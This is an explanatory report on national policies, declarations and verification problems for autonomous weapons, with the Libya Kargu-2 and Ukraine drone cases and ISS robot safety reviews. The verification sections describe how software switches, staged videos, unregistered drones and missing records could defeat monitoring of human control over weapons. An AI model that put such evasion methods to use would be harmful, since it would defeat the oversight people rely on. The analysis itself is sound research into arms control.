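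The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends partly on how forces intend to use them. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and are fielded as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. An outsider who examined such a weapon could not tell which category it was fielded in. Under the directive, commanders need approval before they use it autonomously.

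According to the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, the directive also leaves out police agencies, border agencies and the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad. Foreign sales of autonomous weapons go through existing export procedures. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) warned that the United States would lose exclusive control over such weapons once they left the country.

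The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days to update the directive again and required it to review the text every year. President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so the update was due by 3 September, but none seems to have been published by then. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that the new version cover the software that assigns targets to many drones at once, since that software may soon make the decision to strike.

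Other American documents point towards more autonomy. In April the military revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. According to a passage quoted in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries Bloomberg's account, the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. In September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which will probably not exist for another year, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

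### Britain: involvement that depends on the context

Britain's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Anews' *UK minister* (2023) reports that defence minister James Cartlidge told the House of Commons about this requirement and said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them.

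A calculation with invented numbers shows why context might matter. Suppose the munition's software recognises 95 percent of military vehicles and mistakes 2 percent of civilian vehicles for military ones. If 10 military and 30 civilian vehicles cross the box during the hour, the first vehicle it attacks has roughly a 6 percent chance of being civilian. If the box contains a main road with 2 military and 200 civilian vehicles, the chance is about 68 percent. A British commander could reasonably let the munition select and attack targets on its own in the first box but require a person's approval in the second.

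Unlike a fixed rule, which would treat both boxes alike, the British rule varies with the danger, but the ministry itself judges what the context requires. The ministry also has not firmly defined "fully autonomous". In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged it to adopt a working definition of an autonomous weapon, and it declined. If the phrase covers only machines that no person directs, it excludes the munition, because an officer chose the box and the hour.

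Britain, China and Russia belong to the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions whose Article 36 obliges members to check whether a new weapon would break international law. The United States never ratified the protocol, so Article 36 does not bind it, but it conducts legal reviews as a matter of policy and has the most detailed public procedure of the four countries.

British ministers have considered loosening the policy. In February 2026 the Ministry of Defence began reviewing its rules on autonomous systems, according to TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano*. That spring Al Carns, the armed forces minister, suggested that exceptional circumstances might require removing the human from the decision. One official told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop", according to Semafor's *Militaries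 mull the use of AI in war* (2026).

The UK has kept this wording so far. The industry minister, Luke Pollard, repeated the commitment to context-appropriate involvement in a parliamentary answer reported in UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*. Meanwhile, the Ministry of Defence has hired 26 companies to develop software that speeds up targeting decisions, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026).

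### China and Russia: definitions that exclude the munition

In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, China listed five features of lethal autonomous weapons. They are lethal, they act without human control throughout the task, and nobody can stop them once they have started. They also attack regardless of conditions and targets, and they learn in ways that exceed human expectations.

The munition is lethal, but it has few of the other features, because it searches only for military vehicles, its software does not change in flight, and an officer set its task. If the officer can call it off by radio, it also lacks another of the features. Removing the radio link would make the munition more dangerous but would not bring it under the definition, because China described the features as a set. China has published no counterpart to the American directive, so outsiders cannot tell who would have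 to approve the munition in China.

In its papers for the talks, Russia defines an autonomous weapon as an unmanned machine "other than ordnance" that carries out missions without any operator involvement. A loitering munition explodes on its target, so Russia could call it ordnance and exclude it from the definition. Russia also calls for a human operator or a higher-level control system to be able to change the weapon's mode or shut it down, but that control system could be software.

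| State | Stated rule | Is the munition an autonomous weapon? | What the policy would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Yes | Two senior reviews, unless waived, plus testing and a legal review |
| Britain | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | Unclear, without a working definition | A legal review and a judgement that choosing the box and the hour is enough involvement |
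| China | Human control, with a ban only on weapons that have extreme features | No | A legal review under the 1977 protocol |
| Russia | Human control in whatever form each state chooses | Probably not | A legal review under the 1977 protocol |

All four governments could field the munition and still say they had kept human control, by their own definitions. The United States would require the most approvals before fielding it. Those approvals offer some protection against a badly tested weapon, but they don't require a person to approve the strike on the truck.

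### Declarations that nobody has to sign

In February 2023 the United States proposed a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which resembles its own directive. States that endorse it promise legal reviews, realistic testing, trained operators, senior oversight of the riskiest uses and a way to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped that paragraph before other states formally joined in November 2023. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not.

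The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which has produced three documents. The counts come from RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, from news reports and from the list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026).

| Summit | Document | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
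| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 of the 85 attending, later 45 | No | No |

The 2026 document contains 20 principles. They affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and call for clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. They also call for states to share information about how they oversee such weapons, but only "where consistent with national security" (Free Press Journal, *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*), so each government can decide what to withhold.

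Several delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). This explains wavering allies better than it explains China, which had already stayed out in 2024. For the United States, a change of government is the likelier reason. Trump has since said that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for superintelligence, is his administration's name for AI.)

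The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, gave a more general explanation. According to The Sun, a Malaysian newspaper, he said governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" between restricting themselves and falling behind their adversaries.

His description would fit a ban on attacks without human approval better than it fits the 20 principles, because an army usually benefits from testing its drones and training its operators even if its enemy does neither. A government in a hurry might object to the time testing takes, but the document sets no minimum amount of testing.

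### Understandings between Washington and Beijing

In Lima in November 2024, the leaders of the two largest powers, President Biden and President Xi, agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A White House statement and an official Chinese summary both included this point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The agreement had no inspections, but it may not need many, since leaders have a strong reason of their own to keep software from starting a nuclear war.

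In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for incidents involving AI and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. Such a channel could help if an autonomous drone strayed across a border, because either side could quickly explain that nobody had ordered an attack.

The American and Chinese presidents went further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, at least by the American account. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both Bessent's account and Xinhua's, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under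 human control. Xi's statement is broader and vaguer, and does not mention weapons.

VOA reports that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks. Neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Both governments also have to define a "major" action. Destroying one truck probably isn't one, so the munition could still hunt for targets by itself. Launching a thousand such munitions at once might be, but the officers who drew the thousand boxes could say that humans had been involved.

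American diplomats had taken a different position two months earlier. They and Russia had succeeded in removing from the Geneva text a requirement for a person to verify targets chosen by AI, according to a Washington Post report summarised in UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* (2026). The two positions are compatible if human involvement means only that someone launched the weapon.

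### A supplier refuses a buyer's terms

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, tried to hold the government to a stricter rule by rejecting contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using the models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the Pentagon's response in February and March as unprecedented coercion.

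The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. An appeals court had upheld the blacklisting by the start of October, according to a headline alongside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Anthropic then asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026).

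The White House's June memorandum turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. Agencies must make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system that troops depend on. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy. In practice, the termination rule applies to companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's analysis.

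The government's argument is serious because commanders, unlike companies, answer to elected leaders and the courts for how they use force, and because an army can't rely on a weapon its supplier might switch off during a battle. But a contract that excludes one use from the start differs from a hidden switch because the army knows the limit before it signs and can buy elsewhere. A supplier may also know better than the buyer how often its model makes mistakes.

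"Any lawful use" includes fully autonomous weapons, because neither American law nor Directive 3000.09 forbids them. A company that refuses these terms can keep its own model out of such weapons, but it cannot prevent them from being built if a competitor accepts. Similarly, when the United States refused to sell drones, China sold them instead. Here the government is the buyer and could also punish the company for refusing, much as the government at Hyper Base threatened Asimov's robot company with legislation.

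### Do voluntary rules change what armies do?

Sceptics say that a voluntary rule binds only those who would have followed it anyway. They can point to the United States, which endorsed the first two summit documents, declined the third, and faced no formal penalty. Supporters reply that declarations give officers and engineers a standard to work to, and that armies that train together tend to adopt the same habits.

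In 2021 the Pentagon sent its staff a memo with six tenets for responsible AI, including the monitoring of systems in use. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. But four said their project's requirements were not aligned with them, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment.

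The evidence comes from only ten officials describing their own work, some of the projects were at an early stage, and nobody knows what the teams would have done without the memo. Still, the officials said that more access to people who understood the guidelines would help them comply. By February, the office that teaches the guidelines had filled three of the ten posts it was authorized to fill. The officials seem to have lacked help more than willingness, so a voluntary rule might achieve more with funding for such staff. This applies less to a declaration between states, which have no common employer to send a memo or follow up on it.

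Britain's rule of "context-appropriate human involvement" apparently does restrain its armed forces, since Carns would otherwise have had no reason to want an exception. It does so even though British ministers wrote the rule and can rewrite it. The pressure to rewrite it comes from adversaries who have not accepted the same limit, as Brekelmans's remark would predict.

Some signatories of the 2026 document have something to give up. Ukraine, Türkiye, Pakistan and South Korea all endorsed it, and each has armed drones and hostile neighbours or rivals. Endorsing it may not have led any of them to change a weapon, since the principles are loose enough for most armies to claim that they already comply.

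An example of an army cancelling or redesigning a weapon because of such a rule would be much stronger evidence. The American senior reviews are a likely place to find one, but the Pentagon said it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). In June 2026 DefenseScoop found that the Pentagon still disclosed little about how it applies the directive.

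## Checking from outside whether a weapon was autonomous: Libya and Ukraine

In March 2021 a panel of experts reporting to the UN Security Council wrote that drones able to attack without a link to an operator had hunted retreating fighters in Libya. Journalists asked whether a robot had killed people on its own for the first time, and nobody has established whether one did. Anyone enforcing a rule that requires human control over attacks would have to answer this kind of question, often against the wishes of the government that owns the drone.

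### What the UN panel found in Libya

The drone was the Kargu-2, a small four-rotor aircraft made by the Turkish state-owned company STM. It dives at its target and explodes. An operator can fly it by hand, or it can steer itself using its camera and image-recognition software.

In spring 2020 the UN-backed government in Tripoli, with Turkish help, was driving back the forces of a rival commander, Khalifa Haftar. The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) describes attacks on his convoys and retreating troops by combat drones "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2. The panel wrote that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

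The word "or" leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or a remotely piloted drone carried out any particular attack. The panel described the Kargu-2's programming but did not establish whether the drones had lost or switched off their radio links when they struck. *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters*, a New York Times report, noted that the panel did not say whether anyone was hurt. The panel's phrase "significant casualties" refers to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems, though some readers connected it with the fleeing troops.

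Experts drew different conclusions from the same lines. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints an analysis by the news site The Verge that quotes two of them. Researcher Zachary Kallenborn thought the panel "heavily implies" that the drones used machine learning to attack. Jack McDonald of King's College London said the Kargu-2 could work that way, but nobody necessarily knew whether it had. He added that howitzers and long-range missiles were firing in the same battle, which makes it harder to attribute any death to one weapon.

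The panel was investigating breaches of an arms embargo, so it only had to show that the drone had reached Libya. It listed the Kargu-2 as a Turkish breach, identified on 27 May 2020, and the finding would have been the same even if a pilot had controlled the drone in every attack. The panel also had little access to the people who knew more. Turkey, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates did not fully answer its questions about arms deliveries, and it found all three in repeated breach of their duty to cooperate.

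### What the manufacturer answered

STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, denied that the drone attacks autonomously. According to the EurAsian Times, he told Nikkei Asia that an operator has to press a button and can cancel the attack until the drone strikes. He said the drone uses autonomy only to navigate and to tell people, animals and vehicles apart.

A Turkish defence official, İsmail Demir, also denied the account, but conceded that Turkey could technically field such a capability. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, he says that Turkish forces attack only targets they have identified with complete certainty.

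Both men described how operators use the drone, while the panel described what the drone's software allowed, so all three accounts could be true. STM had advertised learning algorithms on the Kargu-2 for use against vehicles and people. It has since fitted a Kargu with a sensor that homes in on radio signals, and describes that version as "fully autonomous".

Records from the operators' consoles, if anyone kept them, might have settled whether the drones were acting autonomously. Neither Turkey nor the Tripoli government published any, and the drones explode on use.

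Even full records might not have settled the argument, because experts disagree about which weapons count as autonomous. Israel's Harpy, designed in the 1980s, can circle for up to nine hours and dive at any air-defence radar it detects. Its manufacturer calls it autonomous, while others call it just a loitering munition. The UN panel also found a Harpy in Libya, but it attracted far less attention than the Kargu-2. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, argued that governments should settle the definitions because waiting would not make the task easier.

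Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, considers the search for a first robot killing misguided. In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), he argues that commanders can comply with the law of armed conflict without approving each strike, for instance by confining the drone to an area without civilians. He thinks the important question is whether the drone could recognise a fighter who was wounded or surrendering. He is right that legality under existing law depends on such questions, but under a new rule requiring human control, investigators would also have to find out whether a person chose the target.

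### What drones in Ukraine do by themselves

The war in Ukraine has produced much more evidence, but most of it concerns drones that still depend on a person to choose the target. The software may fly the drone, follow a target a person has picked, or pick the target itself. News reports often call drones in all three cases autonomous.

Navigation is the least controversial autonomous function, because a drone can find its own way without selecting a target. Frontline Robotics, a Ukrainian company, spent eight months developing a version of its Linza drone that can fly without satellite navigation, according to the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg, which cites Business Insider. The company says this reduces the mental load on soldiers.

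Tracking starts after an operator has marked a target. In November 2025 a Ukrainian drone lost its link but still hit what was probably a Russian tank, because its software kept following the vehicle the operator had selected. Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), by the weapons specialist Amy McAuliffe, describes this case and a Ukrainian module that guides a drone over the last 500 metres. Some of Russia's Geran drones, which are based on the Iranian Shahed-136, have a similar system.

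The software can also help find the target. A Ukrainian soldier quoted by Radio Svoboda (2026), a US-funded broadcaster, said AI could detect a target a kilometre away and put a box around it even if the operator had not noticed it. The operator still makes the choice if they check the box before approving the attack, but leaves it to the software if they approve every box without looking.

The table lists the main reported cases in which software chose a target or part of one. Salon is the source for all of them except the Bakhmut test.

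| Case | Side | What the software reportedly chose | Basis for the report | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test near Bakhmut, about 2024 | Ukraine | Anything it found in a set area | A drone maker's interview | The drones may have followed a preset program |
| V2U drone, from early 2025 | Russia | Its targets after launch | Ukrainian analysis of wreckage | The parts show what it could do, not what it did in a given attack |
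| Strikes in Crimea, date unknown | Ukraine | Targets, with no radio link to a pilot | A statement by former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov | He gave no date |
| Petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Russia | The exact point to hit | McAuliffe's account | People had chosen the station |

The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) records that the Bakhmut test became public on 10 June 2026, when New Scientist published an interview. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that ten quadcopters flew to the front with no connection and no video. According to Tom's Hardware, piloted drones later inspected the area and counted "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Nobody watched the attacks, so even the people who launched the drones had to work out afterwards what the drones had hit. Small Wars Journal's *Line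 Crossed?* (2026) said that the report, "if true", was the most concrete confirmation so far of a machine killing on its own decision.

The V2U is the only case in the table that rests on physical evidence. Ukrainian analysts found a small Nvidia computer in the wreckage, and the versions they recovered in late 2025 no longer had equipment to communicate with an operator. A drone that cannot receive commands has to carry out its attack alone, but it could still be flying to a target that someone entered before launch. The missing equipment is therefore strong evidence that the drone flew itself, but weaker evidence that it chose its own target. The analysts also worked for one side in the war.

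Three civilians died at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Russian operators had already chosen the station as a target, so a rule that a person must select each target might not have prevented the strike. The law on attacking civilians applies whether or not a person selects the target.

There is no reliable count of autonomous drones at the front. McAuliffe infers from reports of their use that drones with any of these functions are a small share of the millions the two sides have deployed. Ukraine's defence ministry said in August that its units were using more than 70 different systems with AI and computer vision to strike targets, and that it wanted all front-line drones to have such technology eventually. The figure of 70 counts types of system, not drones, and does not show how many can select a target without a person.

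The evidence on ground robots is even weaker. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that machines increasingly hold Ukraine's front line, but a robot can hold a trench under remote control. Ark Robotics, a Ukrainian company, is developing a system to run thousands of aerial drones and ground robots together. One person probably could not direct that many machines, but the plan does not show that any ground robot now chooses whom to shoot.

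### How jamming rewards autonomy

A piloted drone needs a radio link to send video to its pilot and receive commands, and most drones also use satellite signals to find their position. A jammer drowns out these signals with noise. Jamming often works best in the last seconds of an attack, when the drone is low, far from its pilot and close to jammers that protect the target.

Suppose a pilot hits the target in 60 percent of attacks when the link works, but jamming cuts the link in 70 percent of attacks and the drone then misses. The overall success rate is

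0.3 × 0.6 = 18 percent.

Now add tracking software that hits half the time after the link fails. The rate rises to

0.18 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 53 percent.

With these invented numbers, the army needs about two drones for each hit instead of five or six. An army might therefore buy the software even if it performs worse than a pilot with a clear picture.

Tracking doesn't help if the link fails before the pilot has found a target. The drone can then turn back, crash or look for a target by itself. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) describes an operator guiding a drone to an area, where it searches for and identifies the target alone. He gives this as a reason operators will still be needed. But under the definition the Geneva experts agreed on in September, a drone that selects and attacks a target after such a search would probably count as autonomous.

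The same expert warns that if a drone flies 200 kilometres by itself, errors can build up until it endangers civilians or its own side's troops. Armies therefore have their own reason to limit autonomy, at least on long flights.

Ukraine's defence ministry requires a person to verify targets in the final stages of an attack. Fedorov's claim about Crimea is hard to reconcile with that rule, unless someone approved the targets before launch. Following the rule also means the army has to give up attacks that its software could complete, especially where jamming is heaviest. The more each side jams, the more attacks the other has to give up to keep a person in control.

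### Why inspectors cannot simply count the weapons

Arms control has worked best on things that inspectors can see, count or sample. Under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia could each deploy up to 700 long-range missiles and heavy bombers. Each country could watch the other's missile silos and submarine bases by satellite and make up to 18 inspections a year. Even a hidden missile needed a factory, a launcher and a crew, any of which might give it away.

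Chemical plants are harder to judge, because the same equipment can make a pesticide or an ingredient of nerve gas. But inspectors can compare the chemicals entering a plant with the products leaving it. They can also take samples, such as residue from a pipe, that may show what the plant made last month.

A drone's forbidden feature may exist only in software. As Kallenborn put it, "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually." An army could show inspectors drones that wait for an operator's approval, then install a different program after the inspectors leave. Reinstalling the original program before the next visit might remove every trace of the change.

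The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann wrote *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and other scholars. They said that changing a semi-autonomous weapon into a fully autonomous one could be as simple as throwing a software switch, and they considered it "virtually impossible" to verify that the code contained no such option.

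Governments would also refuse to show the code, because it might reveal which vehicles a drone recognises and so how to disguise a vehicle from it. Even a government that agreed could supply a program so confusing that inspectors missed the relevant part. Gubrud pointed out in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (2014) that even clear, well-documented software can be very difficult to interpret.

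Hardware can sometimes prove that a weapon is autonomous. A drone without a radio link, such as the later V2U, must operate on its own. But hardware can hardly prove that a weapon is not autonomous, because a drone that has a radio may still be able to attack without it.

A ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would avoid most of this difficulty. Inspectors could look for a cockpit, and Gubrud and Altmann thought the ban would be straightforward to verify. But few governments would accept it, because it would also take away the remotely piloted drones that dozens of armies now own.

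### A sealed record of every attack

Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking whether a person had ordered an attack, instead of trying to prove that a weapon could not act alone. Every remotely operated weapon would produce a record when it attacked. Its owner would keep the record secret but deposit a code with an international body, and the code would reveal any later change to the record.

The record would contain the video and data the operator saw, the operator's commands, and a second video showing the operator's hands on the controls. It would also identify the operator and the responsible commander. Each of them might carry a physical key required for the weapon to work.

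A device on the control console, called a "glass box" because its design would be public, would then calculate a *hash* of the record, a short code that a computer derives from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same code, and changing even one character gives a different code. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the file, so the international body could store the code without learning any military secrets.

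A toy version shows the principle. Suppose an operator orders an attack on target 07 at 14:03:10, and the record consists only of the number 14031007. The hash is the remainder after dividing by 97:

14031007 = 97 × 144649 + 54.

The glass box stores the code 54 with the time of the order, and inspectors collect it on their next visit. Two months later, witnesses say the drone attacked a bus without any human order. The international body asks for the record, divides the number by 97 and gets 54. The record has not changed since the attack, so investigators can use it to see what the operator ordered.

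If the government had changed the target to 12 to hide a mistake, the number would be 14031012 and the remainder 59, so the codes would not match. In this toy version, about one altered record in 97 would match by luck, and a forger could easily find one. SHA-256, a common modern hash, has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, too many for anyone to find a matching forgery by trial and error.

Gubrud and Altmann also wanted a glass box on the weapon to record when it fired. If the order was given at 14:03:10, a shot at 14:03:22 would fit human control, but the order could not have caused a shot at 14:03:05. The console would send its code to the weapon immediately after the order, so finding that code there would also show that the two had been in contact.

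### What the sealed record would miss

A matching hash shows that nobody has altered a record since the glass box sealed it, but not that the record was true to begin with. A government could feed a staged video into the console, or have an operator press the button for every target the software suggested. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledged that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. The hand video would make fraud take more work, but it would not show whether the operator used any judgement.

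Missing records are a bigger problem, because the scheme depends on governments to register their weapons and fit the boxes. An army could keep a second, unregistered stock of the same drone, leaving investigators with no code to compare. After an attack, the government could say the drone belonged to someone else. In Libya, where several foreign powers were arming the two sides and some did not fully answer the panel's questions, investigators might have struggled to disprove this.

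Governments could also blame the war for missing records, since a shell might destroy a console before inspectors had collected its codes. Treating every missing record as proof of guilt would punish innocent armies, but a guilty army could escape blame if inspectors accepted every excuse.

The single-use drones common in Ukraine would create further problems. An aircraft that fires a missile brings its glass box back, but a drone that dives into a tank destroys its own, so only the console's record would survive. Jamming might also stop the console's code from reaching the drone, so the code's absence would not prove that the drone had acted alone. Boxes and inspections for the millions of drones in use would cost far more than for a few hundred large aircraft.

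The treaty would also have to define which orders count as human control. If an officer orders a drone to attack any vehicle in a valley, the sealed record will show that order accurately, but governments may disagree about whether it is enough. Gubrud and Altmann would require a person to select each target. The Geneva text does not, so the same record could prove a breach of their proposed treaty and compliance with the Geneva text.

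### Could imperfect checks still deter?

Gubrud argued in a 2014 follow-up that the checks need not catch everything, as long as a government fears that exposure would hurt it more than autonomous attacks would help it. He also suggested opening some records at random, which would put pressure on a government even when no witness complained.

Suppose an army registers 1,000 attacks, and in 20 of them the operator pressed the button before any target had appeared on the screen. Inspectors who open 50 records at random have nearly a two-in-three chance of finding at least one of the 20. But if the army made those 20 attacks with unregistered drones, the random checks would find none of them.

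Other evidence could fill part of that gap. Wreckage showed, without Russia's help, that the V2U had no radio. Gubrud and Altmann also wanted national laws requiring soldiers and citizens to report violations, and they expected that the large-scale testing needed for an effective autonomous weapon would be hard to hide. That expectation looks weaker now because companies in Ukraine test new drones at the front, where a test of target selection can look like any other attack on a truck.

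Testimony may also become scarcer once a rule exists. Kokhanovskyy and Fedorov spoke openly about their drones when no international ban applied to them. Under a treaty, they would risk prosecution by making the same statements, though a soldier who objected to the weapons would have a law to cite. Companies' claims of autonomy also call for some caution, because advertising it may win them customers.

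Some bans have held without inspections. Gubrud and Altmann cited the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, which governments have regularly refrained from using. Autonomy is worth more to an army than either weapon, so a ban on it would need a larger expected penalty to hold.

In Libya the investigators established many breaches of the arms embargo. They traced ships by their tracking signals, obtained photographs of armoured vehicles on deck, and named the governments responsible. They still judged the embargo "totally ineffective", because the states supplying the war continued to do so openly. Better records might have shown who chose the Kargu-2's targets, but Turkey had already ignored a binding embargo despite much clearer evidence against it.

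## One joint project compared with many: the International Space Station and the case for central control

Robots built by the American, Canadian, Japanese, European and Russian space agencies have all worked on the International Space Station, where NASA leads a common safety review. The station is the closest any project comes to a central authority over robots from several countries. Fifteen governments signed the agreement behind the station in January 1998.

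Each partner keeps jurisdiction over the modules it supplies and over its own nationals. The United States, through NASA, leads the station's management and sets the overall safety requirements. The agencies try to decide by consensus, but under the memoranda between them, NASA's representative can decide if they cannot agree in time. This keeps a single objection from stopping the work, which can happen in Geneva.

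| Robot | Built for | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Canadarm2 | Canada | Moves cargo and spacecraft outside the station |
| Kibo arm | Japan | Handles experiments outside the Japanese laboratory |
| European Robotic Arm | Europe | Works outside the Russian segment |
| Robonaut 2 | United States | Humanoid that practised with switches and tools |
| Astrobee | United States | Three flying cubes for research |
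| Int-Ball2 | Japan | Flying camera |
| CIMON | Germany | Flying assistant that answers spoken questions |
| Skybot F-850 | Russia | Humanoid that visited for about two weeks in 2019 |

The agencies also share equipment. The American Astrobees recharge in the Japanese laboratory, and CIMON used Astrobee batteries until its own arrived. In 2025 CIMON and Int-Ball2 exchanged data while working together. This was easier because their builders had chosen the same basic robot software.

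### How many failures a robot must survive

NASA's *ISS Safety Requirements Document* (2019) divides hazards into three classes. The worse the possible harm, the more failures the design must survive.

| Hazard | Examples of harm | What the design must survive |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | A bruise or superficial burn | No set number of failures |
| Critical | An injury that needs another crew member's help, or the loss of a major part of the station | Any one failure or operator error |
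| Catastrophic | Death, a disabling injury or the loss of the station | Any two failures or errors together |

The test is older than the station. NASA applied a similar one to equipment that flew on the Space Shuttle.

A robot needs three independent safeguards to survive two failures. If each safeguard fails once in a thousand missions, all three fail together once in a billion. But if they share a power supply that fails once in ten thousand missions, the risk of losing all three is about one in ten thousand. Reviewers therefore look for any single event that could disable more than one safeguard.

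Engineers cannot install three of every part, so they give a window or a pressure tank extra strength instead. NASA prefers builders to remove a hazard through design and, failing that, to add an automatic safety device or an alarm. Procedures and crew training come last, partly because it is hard to verify that an astronaut has understood a safety instruction.

Int-Ball2 shows the advantage of removing a hazard through design. It weighs about 3 kilograms, its shell softens impacts, and its fans are too weak to drive it hard into anyone. The Japanese agency can therefore change the robot's software without removing the main protection, which an army cannot do with a drone that carries a warhead.

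### Robonaut 2 under review

Robonaut 2 began as a head, torso and two arms on a fixed post. Ahlstrom, Diftler and colleagues report in *Robonaut 2 on the International Space Station* that, before the robot's launch in 2011, its developers attended many meetings with NASA's Payload Safety Review Panel and supplied tests and analyses of its safety systems.

One hazard was that the robot might hit an astronaut or the station. Force sensors in its shoulders and separate sensors that measured the torque in each joint guarded against this. Tests showed that either set still worked if the other failed. The computers that read the sensors were in the robot's chest, so this protection would continue if the robot lost contact with the laptop controlling it.

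The review of Robonaut continued in orbit. Ground controllers could send only approved commands, and a second controller checked each one until a program did this instead. When the developers wanted the robot to use tools, reviewers worried that it might let one float away. Robonaut first practised on a board of switches and valves, and the developers added a slower mode for its arms. It then measured the airflow from the station's vents, a tedious job for astronauts.

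Whenever the developers change the robot's code, they repeat a full set of safety tests and discuss the results with the panel before installing the update. This guards against the harmful updates that worried RAND's researchers. It works for one robot with a dedicated team, but it would be slow and expensive for a company that updates its cars every month.

The plan to give Robonaut legs raised new hazards. It would climb by gripping handrails, which could bend or break if it pulled too hard, so it had to measure the force at each foot and shut down above a limit. The leg joints have no brakes, so that an astronaut escaping a fire can push the robot out of a hatchway. Reviewers had accepted flammable Lycra on the robot's shoulders and elbows because it went into a fireproof bag after use. The bag could not be counted on once the robot moved around, so Ahlstrom and colleagues replaced the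 Lycra with a non-flammable fabric. NASA later certified that the upgraded robot's protection against excessive force would still work after two failures.

Robonaut was still unreliable. Astronauts fitted its legs in 2014, but an electrical fault kept it from working properly, and it returned to Earth in 2018. In March 2019 NASA was completing the checks for another flight but had not yet assigned the robot to one.

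### Who can refuse a robot

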